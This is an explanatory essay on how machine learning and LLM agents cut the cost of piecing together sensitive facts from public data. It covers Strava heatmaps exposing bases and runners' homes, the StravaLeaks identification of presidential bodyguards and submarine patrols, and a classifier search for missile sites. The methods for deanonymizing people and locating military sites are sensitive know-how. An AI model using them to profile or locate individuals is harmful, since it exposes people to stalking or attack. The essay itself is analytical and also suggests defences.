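# How machine learning lowers the cost of extracting sensitive facts from public data

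## How harmless-looking public facts add up to a sensitive one

Governments, companies and private people publish a great deal of information because each piece of it looks harmless. Some of those pieces, when combined, reveal things nobody meant to publish, such as where a base is, when a ship sails or who wrote an anonymous post. Patient people have always been able to work these things out by hand. With machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples, parts of that work now take very little effort.

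In a hypothetical example, an island has a small coast guard station. The harbour office posts its fuel-dock bookings online so that fishing crews can plan around them. The local newspaper runs a profile of the patrol crew, which mentions that they always refuel just before a patrol and then stay out for two nights. The coast guard advertises a contract to service the station's boats, and the notice lists only one boat. No editor or official would hesitate to publish any of these facts, but anyone who has read all three can work out which nights the coast is unguarded.

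The reasoning takes about a minute once someone has gathered the relevant items. Gathering them could take weeks, because the bookings, the newspaper's archive and the government's contract notices contain thousands of items, and nothing marks the ones that matter.

### The terms

Public data here means information that anyone can view, download or buy without special authority, including commercial satellite images and the records that phone apps collect. A sensitive fact is one that its subject has good reason to keep from some people, such as a deployment, a patrol schedule or an identity. For example, local fishermen may know which nights the coast guard patrols, but the coast guard would mind only if smugglers knew.

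Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis that answers an intelligence question using only public or commercially available sources. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US spy agencies, defines it in nearly the same way. Journalists, hobbyists and people choosing targets all do OSINT.

The island case is an example of the mosaic effect, in which items that reveal little alone reveal something sensitive in combination. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), a paper on AI systems that combine the results of several tools, traces the idea to intelligence analysis, where unclassified pieces can add up to classified information. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) officially described the effect in 2013 in *M-13-13*, under which a dataset that poses no risk alone may pose one when combined with other available information,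 either to a person's anonymity or to an interest such as security.

*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives a military example of how an adversary might follow an aircraft carrier. In its hypothetical scenario, a news article announces the deployment, Navy press releases confirm the port calls, tracking websites provide coordinates, and relatives of the crew post about visiting the ship. GAO found real tracking data and real family posts online, and Pentagon security officials agreed that the scenario was realistic. This is evidence that the information is available, but not that anyone has used it against a ship.

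Practical obscurity is the protection a fact has because finding it, though possible, takes too much work. The U.S. Supreme Court used the phrase in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), which kept the FBI's criminal-history summaries private even though many of the arrests and convictions in them were on public record somewhere. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) applies it to people who post online under invented names. Deanonymization means linking such a name, or any anonymous record, to a real person, and these people relied on it being too much work to attempt on everyone. A fact can lose its practical obscurity without anyone publishing anything new, because finding it can become easier.

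### What a finding costs

If obscurity is a price, it helps to write the price down:

*cost of a finding = cost of collecting the data + (number of items × cost of looking at each) + (number of candidates × cost of checking each)*

The items are everything the searcher has to go through, and the candidates are the few that look promising. Looking includes matching, which means judging whether two items concern the same boat, person or place. Checking means verifying a candidate, for example by finding an independent source, ordering a fresh image or phoning someone.

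Suppose an analyst has 10,000 public photographs of harbours and wants to find the ten that show a patrol boat. Collecting the photographs costs $500. The analyst earns $30 an hour and spends half a minute looking at each one, which adds $2,500. Twenty look promising, and checking each of those for ten minutes adds another $100. About four fifths of the total cost is for the first look through the photographs, almost all of which show no patrol boat.

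A machine learning classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort new items into categories. For example, someone collects a few thousand harbour pictures and labels each "patrol boat" or "no patrol boat". Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The program then scores each new picture, and the analyst examines those that score above some threshold. Running it might cost a tenth of a cent per picture.

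Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right. If the classifier flags nine of the ten pictures of patrol boats and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 pictures, its recall is 90%. Its precision is about 8%, because nine of the roughly 109 pictures it flagged show patrol boats.

The base rate, meaning the share of searched items that contain the thing sought, is only one in a thousand here, so even a small error rate on the many ordinary pictures produces far more false alarms than true hits. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures had shown patrol boats, the same classifier would have flagged 900 correctly and 90 wrongly, for a precision of 91%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

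Precision feeds straight into the cost model, because every false alarm is one more candidate to check.

| Who looks | Time per check | Collecting | Looking | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 10 minutes | $500 | $2,500 | $100 | $3,100 |
| Classifier | 10 minutes | $500 | $10 | $545 | $1,055 |
| Analyst | 1 hour | $500 | $2,500 | $600 | $3,600 |
| Classifier | 1 hour | $500 | $10 | $3,270 | $3,780 |

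The classifier made looking 250 times cheaper, but the total cost fell only to about a third, and the classifier missed a boat. Where each check takes an hour, the classifier costs more than it saves. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever the target is rare and confirming it is slow.

A searcher can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more true matches. Lermen and colleagues tested a system that matches anonymous profiles, using pairs they made by splitting Reddit users' histories in two. They estimated that if only one profile in 10,000 had a counterpart, the system could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. The estimate is fragile when counterparts are that rare, because they tested 5,000 profiles without one, and by their formula a single false match among those would have cut the estimated precision to roughly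 4%.

### What language models add

The table leaves out the work of building the classifier, which belongs under collecting because somebody has to gather and label the examples. A large language model (LLM) removes much of that work, because a user can describe the job in a sentence or two and needs no labelled examples. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and reason about it, and many can also read images.

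*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a well-known privacy attack from 2008, in which researchers built a formula by hand to match a few known film ratings to an anonymous Netflix record. Given plain instructions and two slightly altered ratings from one viewer, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79% of trials, against 56% to 60% for the hand-built formula. Claude 4.5 did so in only 53%, so skipping the engineering work did not give reliable accuracy with every model. With four or more ratings, both models were right more than 90% of the time.

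LLMs can also help with the two parts of the work that classifiers don't, collecting the data and checking the results. With a search engine attached, an LLM can run as an agent, a program that works through a task in steps. It can then collect web pages itself and do some of the checking by comparing a candidate with other public records. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent and human experts the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and asked for facts about each. The experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% were correct. Chen and colleagues put the agent's cost at under $3 a person.

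The agent was about five times as fast per fact. But at 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, which anyone acting on the profile would have to find. Chen and colleagues also chose people with unusually full public records. However, the models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Software does not change the price of a satellite image or a commercial database. It also cannot do checks that require a new observation. For example, an analyst may have to wait for the next satellite pass to see whether a ship has moved.

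### Three causes that are easy to confuse

While software has made analysis easier, people have also begun publishing far more data, and sellers charge less for it. The effects of these two changes are easily mistaken for effects of the software. Amy Zegart's *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (2023) attributes the rise of open-source work on nuclear weapons to commercial satellites, the internet and AI. Satellites and the internet mainly affect the supply of data.

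The number of internet users grew from one billion in 2005 to six billion in 2025, according to *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This growth makes it more likely that a revealing item exists, but it also adds items to search through, which offsets part of the benefit for someone searching without software. Sometimes publication alone is enough to expose a sensitive fact. GAO cites a 2011 Defense Intelligence Agency report on a military enthusiast whose social media posts about personnel movements and operating locations gave away details of US air operations over Libya. The fitness app Strava's heatmap likewise showed the outlines of bases to people who simply looked at it.

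Data brokers gather personal records from court files, online purchases, phone location data and similar sources, and sell the result. Their customers have no search to automate, because the broker has already collected and matched the records. *Brokering Safety*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes an industry that thrives on removing the difficulty of compiling such records. GAO notes that researchers at Duke University bought personal data on US service members for as little as 12.5 cents each. US agencies also buy detailed records of Americans' movements and associations, according to an essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, which argues that LLMs add to the risk.

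In the cost model, publication adds items, lower market prices make them cheaper to collect, and automation reduces the work of searching them. As a rough test, the software was only a convenience if a patient person with the same data could have found the fact by hand in a reasonable amount of time.

### The assumption under test

Most decisions to publish rest on the usually unstated assumption that an item that is safe alone is safe to publish. The island example shows that this assumption can fail, but it was a good rule of thumb for a long time because there were too many combinations to check by hand. Ten thousand items make about 50 million pairs and more than 160 billion sets of three. A searcher therefore had to start from a suspicion, and most people had none worth the expense of checking. Ko and colleagues make the same point about anonymous records, which stayed anonymous in practice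 because identifying people was expensive, though never impossible.

The assumption that sensitive facts are too expensive to piece together from public data never applied to large intelligence services. The US intelligence budget for 2025 was $101.1 billion, enough to pay for extensive searches. The assumption held for anyone to whom a fact was worth less than the cost of finding it, and that group shrinks as searching gets cheaper.

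The number of possible combinations of public facts also limited publishers. Officials can judge a document on its own before release, but they could never feasibly check it against everything else in public, including whatever others would publish later, so they could only review documents one at a time.

Public facts may not usually add up to a sensitive one. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, wrote public records for sixteen invented firms and asked six automated systems, four of them LLMs, 128 questions about the firms' private affairs. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the right answer. A program could have got most of the correct answers by giving the most common answer every time, without reading the records. If few firms are about to be taken over, for example, a system that answers "no takeover" for every firm will nearly always be right. Al Ameen therefore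 splits a system's score into correct readings and lucky guesses. The first part is the share of answers the record supports multiplied by how often the system reads those correctly. Because the firms were synthetic, the proportions may not carry over to real ones, but the split does, and it is a reason to check how much of any impressive result guessing could have produced.

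## Fitness-app maps and the military bases they revealed

Strava is an app that records runs, bike rides and other exercise through the GPS receiver in a phone or watch. On 1 November 2017 the company released a new version of its Global Heatmap, a world map that shows users' routes as glowing lines on a dark background. The map drew on more than a billion activities by over 10 million people, or three trillion GPS points, according to the cycling news site road.cc (2017). Strava built it with its division that supplies activity data to city planners, as Bicycle Retailer reported in *Strava releases updated Global Heatmap* (2017).

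The map was online for almost three months before anyone pointed out that it posed a military problem. On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old student of international security at the Australian National University, wrote on Twitter that US bases were clearly identifiable. He posted images of what looked like American outposts in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria and a guard patrol in the Russian-held part of Syria. According to *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018), other people had added a French base in Niger, an Italian one in Djibouti and suspected CIA sites by the following Monday evening.

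### From GPS tracks to brightness

A GPS watch stores a run as a list of positions. Strava's software lays these positions over a fine grid of pixels and counts how many activities passed through each one. The published map doesn't include names or show which points belong to the same run. *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns* (Klein, Willberg and colleagues, 2026), which used the map to study cycling, reports that a pixel covers about 2.4 metres at the closest zoom.

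Raw counts would make a poor picture. The busiest paths have tens of thousands of passes and most paths have a handful, so a single worldwide scale would leave nearly everything black. Strava therefore sets each pixel's brightness by comparing it with its surroundings. Klein and colleagues, following a description by Strava's Drew Robb, name the technique as histogram equalization, which works over a tile of 256 by 256 pixels and the tiles next to it. In its simplest form the rule is:

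*brightness = 255 × the share of active pixels nearby whose count is no higher than this pixel's*

Suppose a city park and a desert base each have ten active pixels, and within each site no two pixels have the same number of passes. The park's busiest pixel has 30,000 passes. At the base, three soldiers run the same loop along the fence on 20 evenings, so the busiest pixel there has 60 passes.

| Pixel | Passes, park | Passes, base | Brightness on one worldwide scale, park | Brightness on one worldwide scale, base | Brightness on the local scale, both |
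|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 30,000 | 60 | 255 | 0.5 | 255 |
| Fifth busiest | 900 | 9 | 8 | 0.1 | 153 |
| Quietest | 40 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 26 |

If brightness were scaled worldwide, the base would be invisible, because its brightest pixel would reach only 0.5 out of 255. Strava scaled brightness locally, which made the soldiers' loop exactly as bright as the park. Strava had a good reason for this, since people looking for a running route in a small town want to see the routes there, however few people use them.

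The scaling also limits what a viewer can learn from the map. Klein and colleagues compared the brightness of the cycling layer with official bicycle counts in 29 cities. In more than half of the cities, the rank correlation was below 0.4 (it would be 1 if both put the streets in the same order). When they multiplied brightness by a measure of how many shops, stations and similar places were nearby, the correlation rose above 0.7 in all 13 European cities. The local scaling had probably removed much of the difference between busy and quiet neighbourhoods.

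Ruser claimed more for the map than this allows. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, he wrote that it showed how often people used each route and which buildings in a base had the highest concentration of forces. The map can show which paths inside one base get more use than others, but not how many people are there. One keen runner may appear brighter on it than a whole barracks of soldiers who don't use the app.

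### Why the bases stood out

Local scaling exposed the bases only because few other people ran nearby. According to Ruser, nobody can tell a military track from a civilian one where Strava is popular. In many war zones, though, almost nobody uses it except foreign troops, so their bases show up as bright patches on an otherwise black map. People can still identify military tracks in popular areas if civilians cannot enter the site. Ruser's example is the main US Army base in Seoul, where the city is full of runners but the tracks inside the fence belong to people with access.

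This made searching very easy. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), a guide by open-source investigators, quotes a Twitter user who said finding sensitive sites took less than a minute. His example was an air-defence battery in Yemen, at the only spot in its city with noticeable Strava activity.

Strava had already collected the data and done most of the work of searching it. Searching a billion separate tracks would have taken a computer and some skill, but someone with the heatmap only had to scroll.

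Someone still had to check what the bright patches were, and Bellingcat's guide is mostly about how to do that. It recommends comparing a patch with older satellite images and with Wikimapia, a map that volunteers annotate. One patch in Syria turned out to be an oil well. A strange geometric pattern in the Nevada desert, which could have passed for an underground base, was the site of the Burning Man festival. Another bright patch, in the Atlantic at latitude zero, longitude zero, probably came from people feeding the app false positions, since those coordinates are the easiest to type.

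Bellingcat also found that the map missed a lot. One of the largest Russian military camps near the Ukrainian border showed little activity, although thousands of soldiers had passed through it in three years. Recall was high for Western forces and low for others because Americans used Strava and Russians mostly did not. Using the heatmap to compare deployments would therefore have given badly wrong results.

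Bellingcat judged that most, if not all, of the "secret" sites people were sharing had already appeared in local reporting. Published reports had mentioned the Yemeni battery a year earlier. The map also showed movement inside and around the sites, such as jogging loops and possible patrol routes, which a satellite image does not show. The data stopped in September 2017, as Hsu points out, so nobody could use it to follow a patrol in real time.

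### Anonymous people and visible groups

Strava had removed users' names from the heatmap. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses the heatmap as a teaching example, says that nothing malfunctioned in 2017 or in later Strava incidents. The company displayed the data as intended, under users' sharing settings.

Adding everyone's tracks together does protect individuals better than deleting names alone. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movement records of 100,000 people in Japan. It estimated each person's home as the area where they most often appeared at night, and their workplace in a similar way. About 68% of the people had a combination of home and work areas that nobody else in the data shared. Anyone with a list of employees and their addresses could attach names to many of these records. The heatmap removes the link between home and workplace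 because it keeps only a count for each place.

The location of a base is a fact about a group, so an adversary can find it without knowing which soldier ran along the fence. Adding more runners to the map makes each one harder to identify, but it also exposes the base more by sharpening its outline.

The same mismatch affects consent, because one person's privacy setting can't protect a secret that others can reveal. Strava let users opt out of the heatmap, but doing so removed only their own tracks. If 95% of a 200-person garrison had opted out, the other ten people's tracks would still have shown the perimeter, and three were enough in the table above.

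### Finding homes on the heatmap

Anonymity can also fail for individuals in places with few users. If one person in a small town runs a great deal, the line of heat may lead to that person's door. Kevin Childs, Daniel Nolting and Anupam Das of North Carolina State University tested this on the heatmap in *Heat Marks the Spot* (2023). Working by hand, they first found three towns where a single very active user explained the only bright spot at a house. They then automated the search in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, where they could get voter registration records to check their answers.

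Over a month, their program took 491,463 screenshots of the heatmap. Image-processing software removed the heat on roads and kept the places where a track ended at a house, which gave 143,799 candidate points. Separately, they searched the voter records for Strava users who listed a home town in those states. Only 37% matched, which left 11,165 users whose home addresses they knew.

For 31.7% of these users, the home was within 100 metres of some candidate point. For a user with 308 recorded activities, the average in the data, the figure was 37.5%. A town can have many candidate points, and the map doesn't show which one belongs to whom, so these percentages don't mean that the method identified a third of people's homes.

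Childs and colleagues also do not report how many homes would be that close to a point by chance, which could be a fair number in a dense suburb. They inspected 20 of the matches by hand, and 17 showed a clear notch of heat at the house. Of the other three, one user lived near a trail, one had a neighbour who was producing the heat, and one had too little heat for a person to see. This is somewhat reassuring, although 20 is a small sample.

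An attacker would have to visit the candidate points. Childs and colleagues estimate that someone willing to visit 20 places could try this in 262 of the 638 cities they studied, and that 62.5% of attempts would find nobody. The software made searching almost effortless, but checking the results on foot is slow and conspicuous. That may not be much of an obstacle for a stalker with one victim in mind, in a town with two candidate points.

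The heatmap can include routes even from private accounts. When Childs and colleagues wrote, it also ignored the zones that users can set to hide the start and end of a route. To keep their routes off the map, users had to opt out of sharing aggregated data, which NC State (2023) says removes the routes entirely.

Strava told the researchers that it does not show heat unless several users are active in an area, according to Quartz. The researchers had still confirmed some home addresses. Both could be true if several people use a street but only one turns into a particular driveway. In its public reply, printed in The Independent, Strava said it does not share data without users' permission.

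Childs and colleagues proposed that Strava blank out the strip between houses and the road, or apply the hidden zones to the heatmap. They also proposed showing a path only if a minimum number of people had used it, which would hide a lone runner's driveway but would not protect a base where thirty soldiers share the perimeter road.

### The company and the Pentagon respond

In January 2018 Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, acknowledged that service members, aid workers and others abroad might have drawn attention to sensitive places by sharing their location where few other people did. He promised to work with governments on sensitive data and simplify the privacy settings. Ruser wrote soon afterwards that Strava had stopped outsiders from extracting individual users' data and had removed some of the activity shown on its heat map in places such as Syria and Iraq.

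People disagreed about who was at fault. Lynette Nusbacher, a military historian whom Hsu interviewed, thought Strava had only offered a service and that soldiers had needed better training. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the company should take the map offline until it had worked with the government to remove the sensitive data. Scharre's argument seems stronger for the heatmap, since only Strava could see all the tracks together before publication. A soldier could know that he was sharing a run, but hardly that it would stand out on the map because few other people in the province shared theirs.

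The US military had mostly tolerated fitness trackers, and the Army had even promoted them in a pilot programme. A memo of 3 August 2018 from Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan then barred personnel deployed in operational areas from using location features on any device, government-issued or not (Garamone, 2018, *New DoD policy bars GPS-enabled devices in deployed settings*). The memo did not ban the devices themselves, according to PBS. Elsewhere it only advised leaders to consider the risks (Bertuca, 2018, *DOD bans geolocation apps in operational areas*).

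This was a sensible response to the map, since only the deployed forces stood out on it. But it left out people who exercise at home, and the later cases show that their workouts can reveal just as much.

### From the map to named people

Strava's heatmap doesn't name users, but its ordinary pages do, in user profiles and in rankings on short stretches of route called segments. A profile links the places where one person has exercised. Within days of Ruser's first post, a researcher named Paul Dietrich claimed to have used data from Strava's website to follow a French soldier from a deployment abroad all the way home. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, described a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which Chinese analysts follow a Taiwanese soldier from a known missile base to others they did not know about.

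In 2024, Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer of the French newspaper Le Monde began publishing investigations under the name StravaLeaks, starting with President Emmanuel Macron's bodyguards. *Running Into Open Secrets*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, explains their method. They looked for people who exercised near Macron's weekend house, where few others would run, rather than in Paris, where thousands do. They used a short program to map each person's recorded activities, compared these with Macron's foreign trips, and then checked photographs to see whether the person had been standing next to him. Once they had identified a bodyguard, they could often work out where the president was going to stay.

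Searching a well-chosen place raises the base rate. Presidential bodyguards are a tiny fraction of all the runners in Paris, so nearly every candidate from a citywide search would be a false alarm, but they may be most of the runners on a quiet road by the president's house.

The same approach worked on the US Secret Service. From 150 profiles at its training ground, the reporters identified 26 people who protected President Joe Biden. They also tracked Vladimir Putin's guards, starting from a compound on the Black Sea. The approach failed in several other countries. The reporters could not find Xi Jinping's guards because people in China do not use Strava. The German chancellor has no isolated house or training ground to start from, and too few of the British prime minister's and Turkish president's guards were on the app.

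Macron's security service declined to speak to the reporters, and the Secret Service said only that it would investigate. Strava said it expected people in sensitive jobs to use the privacy controls. Bourdon largely agreed that the controls were good, but said most of the people he was interested in had not used them.

In January 2025 Le Monde reported on Île Longue, the Brittany base of France's four ballistic-missile submarines. More than 450 Strava users had been active there over ten years, many under their own names, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (2025). Staff hand in their phones before entering. But their smartwatches could record a run without a phone or a connection, and the data reached Strava after they left, according to Nilsson-Julien's *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive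 information through Strava app* (2025).

In this case, gaps in the data were revealing, because a submarine's crew cannot upload workouts while on patrol. One crew member recorded 16 activities in January 2023, ran near the submarines' moorings on 3 February, and then recorded nothing until 25 March. Two other users stopped and resumed at about the same times, according to The EurAsian Times. An injury or a holiday could explain one gap, but three matching gaps among people who work at a submarine base are hard to explain except by a patrol.

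One of the three later joked on the app that it was hard to resume exercise after more than two and a half months in a "poo box". The dates show a gap of only 50 days, so the joke is better evidence that the gap was a patrol than of how long it lasted. A gap shows a patrol's length only after the patrol ends. An adversary could use a series of gaps to learn how long patrols tend to last, but not where the submarine went.

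The French Navy called the situation problematic but said it was not a major risk to the base's operations. That may be fair, since the gaps reveal little about a submarine's position. The delay is harder to excuse, because the local newspaper Le Télégramme had published a similar investigation of the same base in 2018.

The case of the carrier Charles de Gaulle was more urgent because the information was fresh. *French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle tracked via Strava activity* (Paganini, 2026) describes how, on 13 March 2026, during the Iran war, a young naval officer recorded a run at sea on a public Strava profile. Le Monde found the run, then located the carrier in a satellite image taken the same day. The newspaper thought the officer was on either the carrier or one of its escorts (Newsday, 2026).

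Macron had already announced that the carrier group was moving to the eastern Mediterranean, as The Maritime Executive (2026) noted, and its commander briefed reporters by video on the day of the run. The run revealed the carrier's position. Finding a warship in satellite images of an entire sea takes a lot of work if the searcher does not know where to begin. A carrier can also sail several hundred kilometres in a day, so its position is useful only for hours, and an old heatmap does not help locate it.

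A French military spokesman, Colonel Guillaume Vernet, said that the officer's use of the app broke current guidelines and that the command was taking "appropriate measures". He added that the navy restricts connected devices according to the threat level. Le Monde's *'StravaLeaks'* (2026) reported that the flaw remained despite the newspaper's earlier revelations.

Other countries have had the same problem. In August 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the head of Dutch military intelligence had kept his Strava activities public from 2018 to 2025, and that its reporters had used them to work out his home address (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Military intelligence chief exposed his home address on Strava*). The same month, Intelligence Online reported that French military counter-intelligence had been warning bases for months about connected devices and certain apps (*BYD, Tesla, Strava,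 Tinder… La DRSD met en garde les bases militaires*, 2026).

In September the Belgian newspaper De Morgen found about 4,000 service members who had logged exercise at six Belgian and NATO sites since 2014. About two thirds had public profiles, according to The Brussels Times' *Thousands of Belgian military personnel share sensitive data via running app Strava* (2026). Belgium had tightened its rules on personal smartphones in 2018, the same year as the Pentagon, but such rules depend on thousands of people remembering them on every run.

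### Harm and benefit so far

Hsu found no evidence in January 2018 that any country or armed group had used the heatmap to hurt anyone. The nearest thing to a case since then is from Krasnodar, where a gunman killed a former Russian submarine commander during one of his regular jogs. Ukrainians had accused the commander of a missile attack that killed 23 civilians. GIJN recounts that a few hours after the shooting, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence "liked" the last run on the commander's Strava profile, while denying that his department was involved. The profile would have shown an attacker where the commander ran, but it is not known whether the killers used it.

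In 2007 Iraqi insurgents used another kind of shared location data, geotagged photographs, which carry their coordinates in the file, to destroy four US attack helicopters on the ground, Hsu reports. No attack has been proven to have used Strava data, but that is weak reassurance, because an army that used the app to choose a target would have no reason to announce it.

Fitness-app data also has benefits. Klein and colleagues' corrected heatmap could give planners a picture of cycling in cities that have few official counts. The features that exposed Macron's bodyguards have also made useful investigations possible. Reporters from Netra News, Deutsche Welle and Süddeutsche Zeitung used a Strava run to place a former member of a Bangladeshi "death squad" in the Central African Republic, where he was serving as a UN peacekeeper. The work on Putin's guards added evidence about a palace that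 he denies having.

### What people did and what automation would change

Machine learning played almost no part here. Strava's map comes from counting and ranking. Ruser and the people who followed him compared it with satellite images and old news stories. Le Monde's reporters wrote small scripts to put activities on a map or a timeline, but did the identifying themselves. Even the North Carolina study describes fixed rules for comparing images, not a trained model. A patient person could have found most of these facts by hand, and usually someone did, so by the rough test in the previous section the software was a convenience.

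The North Carolina study worked at a much larger scale than the others. At ten seconds a picture, a person would need about 1,365 hours, or some 34 working weeks, to look through its 491,463 screenshots. The program took a month and ran unattended. Profiles are also slow to check by hand. Le Monde's reporters could carefully study 150 people from a training ground, but they gave up on the German chancellor because the search was too cumbersome. Software that compares every profile with a list of known events would make it harder for someone to go unnoticed among the many users in a big city.

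Automation would also let someone watch continuously. De Morgen's 4,000 profiles are too many for a reporter to read every morning, and few enough for a program. A language model could read the comments as well, including jokes about poo boxes, which until now only a curious human would have noticed. (Matching people by their writing alone is a different and harder problem.)

A program could still search only the data that Strava makes available. The company has restricted access before, although Bourdon and Schirer say their method still worked in more recent reporting. A program also could not find Chinese bodyguards on Strava, because people in China don't use the app.

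Defenders could automate the same work. Strava could flag any isolated cluster of activity in a war zone before each monthly update. A defence ministry knows where its bases are and which are secret, so it could list the public profiles that appear inside them and ask their owners to change a setting. This search is much easier than the one its adversaries face. The ministry would have to be careful about asking Strava to blank out secret sites. A blank patch in an empty desert looks like the rest of the desert, but in a city full of runners it would be nearly as conspicuous as the base.

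## Finding missile sites in satellite images: an experiment that measured the time saved

None of the Strava searches used a trained classifier, so they give little idea of how much labour one saves. Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri measured this directly in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017). They asked several people to find missile sites in satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area roughly the size of Portugal. People who searched the images unaided took about 60 hours on average, while those who looked only at places a classifier had picked out took about 42 minutes.

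Surface-to-air missiles are fired from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a connecting road and earth banks around each pad. This pattern is easy to recognise from above, even when the missiles are elsewhere.

### Training on 94 examples

The team checked a public compilation of missile sites around the world against commercial satellite images, which left 2,209 usable examples. They trained the classifier for this search on only the 94 examples that were in China but outside the search area. The compilation also listed 14 sites inside the area. If the team had trained on those, the classifier might have recognised places it had already seen, and the experiment would have shown little about whether it could find new ones.

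A classifier also needs examples of places without missile sites. For each site, the team used four locations, five kilometres to its north, south, east and west. The countryside there looks much like that around the site, so the classifier had to learn to recognise launch pads rather than the local landscape.

The team had only 470 images, which a neural network with 48 million adjustable numbers can memorise. They therefore started from a network that had already learned to pick out shapes and textures from 1.2 million ordinary photographs, and needed only to adjust it. This technique is called transfer learning.

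The researchers also expanded their set of examples by altering each image. They made a black-and-white copy, then shifted both versions into 33 positions, mirrored them and rotated them in steps of five degrees. This produced 2 × 33 × 2 × 72 = 9,504 versions of each image, turning 94 sites into 893,376 images. The mirrored and rotated copies taught the network to recognize a missile site in any orientation. Going from the original examples to a trained classifier took about 23 hours on one server.

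The team tested the classifier on examples held back from training. Its average accuracy was 98.2%, where accuracy means the average of recall and the share of non-sites it correctly rejected. The same kind of network trained on the worldwide collection, with over 20 times as many examples, reached only 96.4%. Marcum and colleagues concluded that it may be worth training a separate classifier for each region. But the comparison is not quite fair, because they tested each network on the kind of site it was trained on, and Chinese sites resemble one another more than the world's sites do. A fair comparison would test both networks on the same Chinese images.

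### From 90,000 square kilometres to 2,079 candidates

The satellite company DigitalGlobe supplied the images, in which each pixel covers about a metre of ground. Marcum and colleagues left out some rural areas that had only coarser images, so the software searched 88,643 square kilometres. They downloaded the images of this area as about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 metres on a side.

The classifier could judge only a square about 256 metres wide at a time, so the program slid a window of that size across each tile in 64-metre steps. Neighbouring squares overlapped by three quarters, so a site that straddled the edge of one square would be near the middle of another. Each tile yielded 289 squares, and the whole area yielded 19.7 million.

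The classifier gave every square a confidence score. The team kept only the 9,278 squares that scored at least 99%, about one in 2,100.

Overlapping squares often show the same place, so another program grouped the detections. It moved each detection towards the densest group within 150 metres until none moved any further, then counted each group as one candidate. This left 2,079 candidates, covering 0.15% of the area. The program ranked them by how many detections lay close together, since a real site usually produces detections in several squares.

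A web page then showed the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The searcher looked at each picture and pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it.

### The base rate and the one-second check

The search area contained about 1.35 million separate 256-metre squares and 16 missile sites, a base rate of about one in 85,000. The candidate list included 15 of the 16 sites and 2,064 places without one, so its precision was 0.7%, or about 138 false candidates for every real one.

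The classifier was very good despite this low precision. It raised a false alarm at only about one in 650 empty squares. For half the candidates to be real, that rate would have had to be one in 90,000.

The laboratory tests overestimated the false alarms. At the 99% threshold, the classifier had wrongly accepted 1.6% of the test images without a site. At that rate it would have flagged about 315,000 of the 19.7 million squares, 34 times as many as it did. This is probably because the test images came from near missile sites, where the land is similar, while much of the search area was easier to dismiss.

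The system saved time because people could reject false candidates quickly. The four novices took 42.3 minutes on average to go through 2,079 candidates, or 1.2 seconds per candidate. If each check had taken more than about 99 seconds, checking the candidates would have taken longer than searching the whole area by eye.

A person can do this in a second because they only have to check whether the picture shows launch pads in a recognisable pattern. Finding out whether a site is in use takes much longer. Marcum and colleagues note that a single image is often not enough to tell, since crews move the launchers between sites or hide them in nearby buildings. But an analyst would have to investigate this only for the 15 or so candidates that remained after the first look.

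### How well people did with and without the classifier

The unaided searchers were three students who each had 500 to 900 hours of experience with satellite images, and their supervisor rated them well above average. The novices had no such experience. Both groups got an hour's briefing and about 15 sample pictures of missile sites. Two people with at least 1,000 hours of experience also used the classifier. The table gives each group's averages, including F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is 100% when a searcher finds every site with no false alarms.

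| Searchers | Time | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experienced students, unaided | 59.9 hours | 85.4% | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Four novices with the classifier | 42.3 minutes | 85.9% | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| Two experts with the classifier | 43.0 minutes | 93.8% | 100% | 96.8% |

Excluding the time the students spent on areas the software had skipped, Marcum and colleagues estimate that the unaided search took 57.2 hours, 81 times as long as the assisted one. The novices did as well as the experienced students but not as well as the experts, who found more sites and made no false claims. No expert searched unaided, so the experiment can't show how much the classifier helps experts. One of the two experts was Davis, who co-wrote the study and had prepared the briefing.

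The experiment had only 16 sites, so missing one lowers recall by about six percentage points. Three of the novices found 14 or 15 sites, but the fourth found only 11 and rejected four that were shown on the screen. Such mistakes are a risk when someone presses the same key a thousand times in a row. The unaided students' results varied about as much, from 12 sites to 15, and the one who found 15 took 77 hours.

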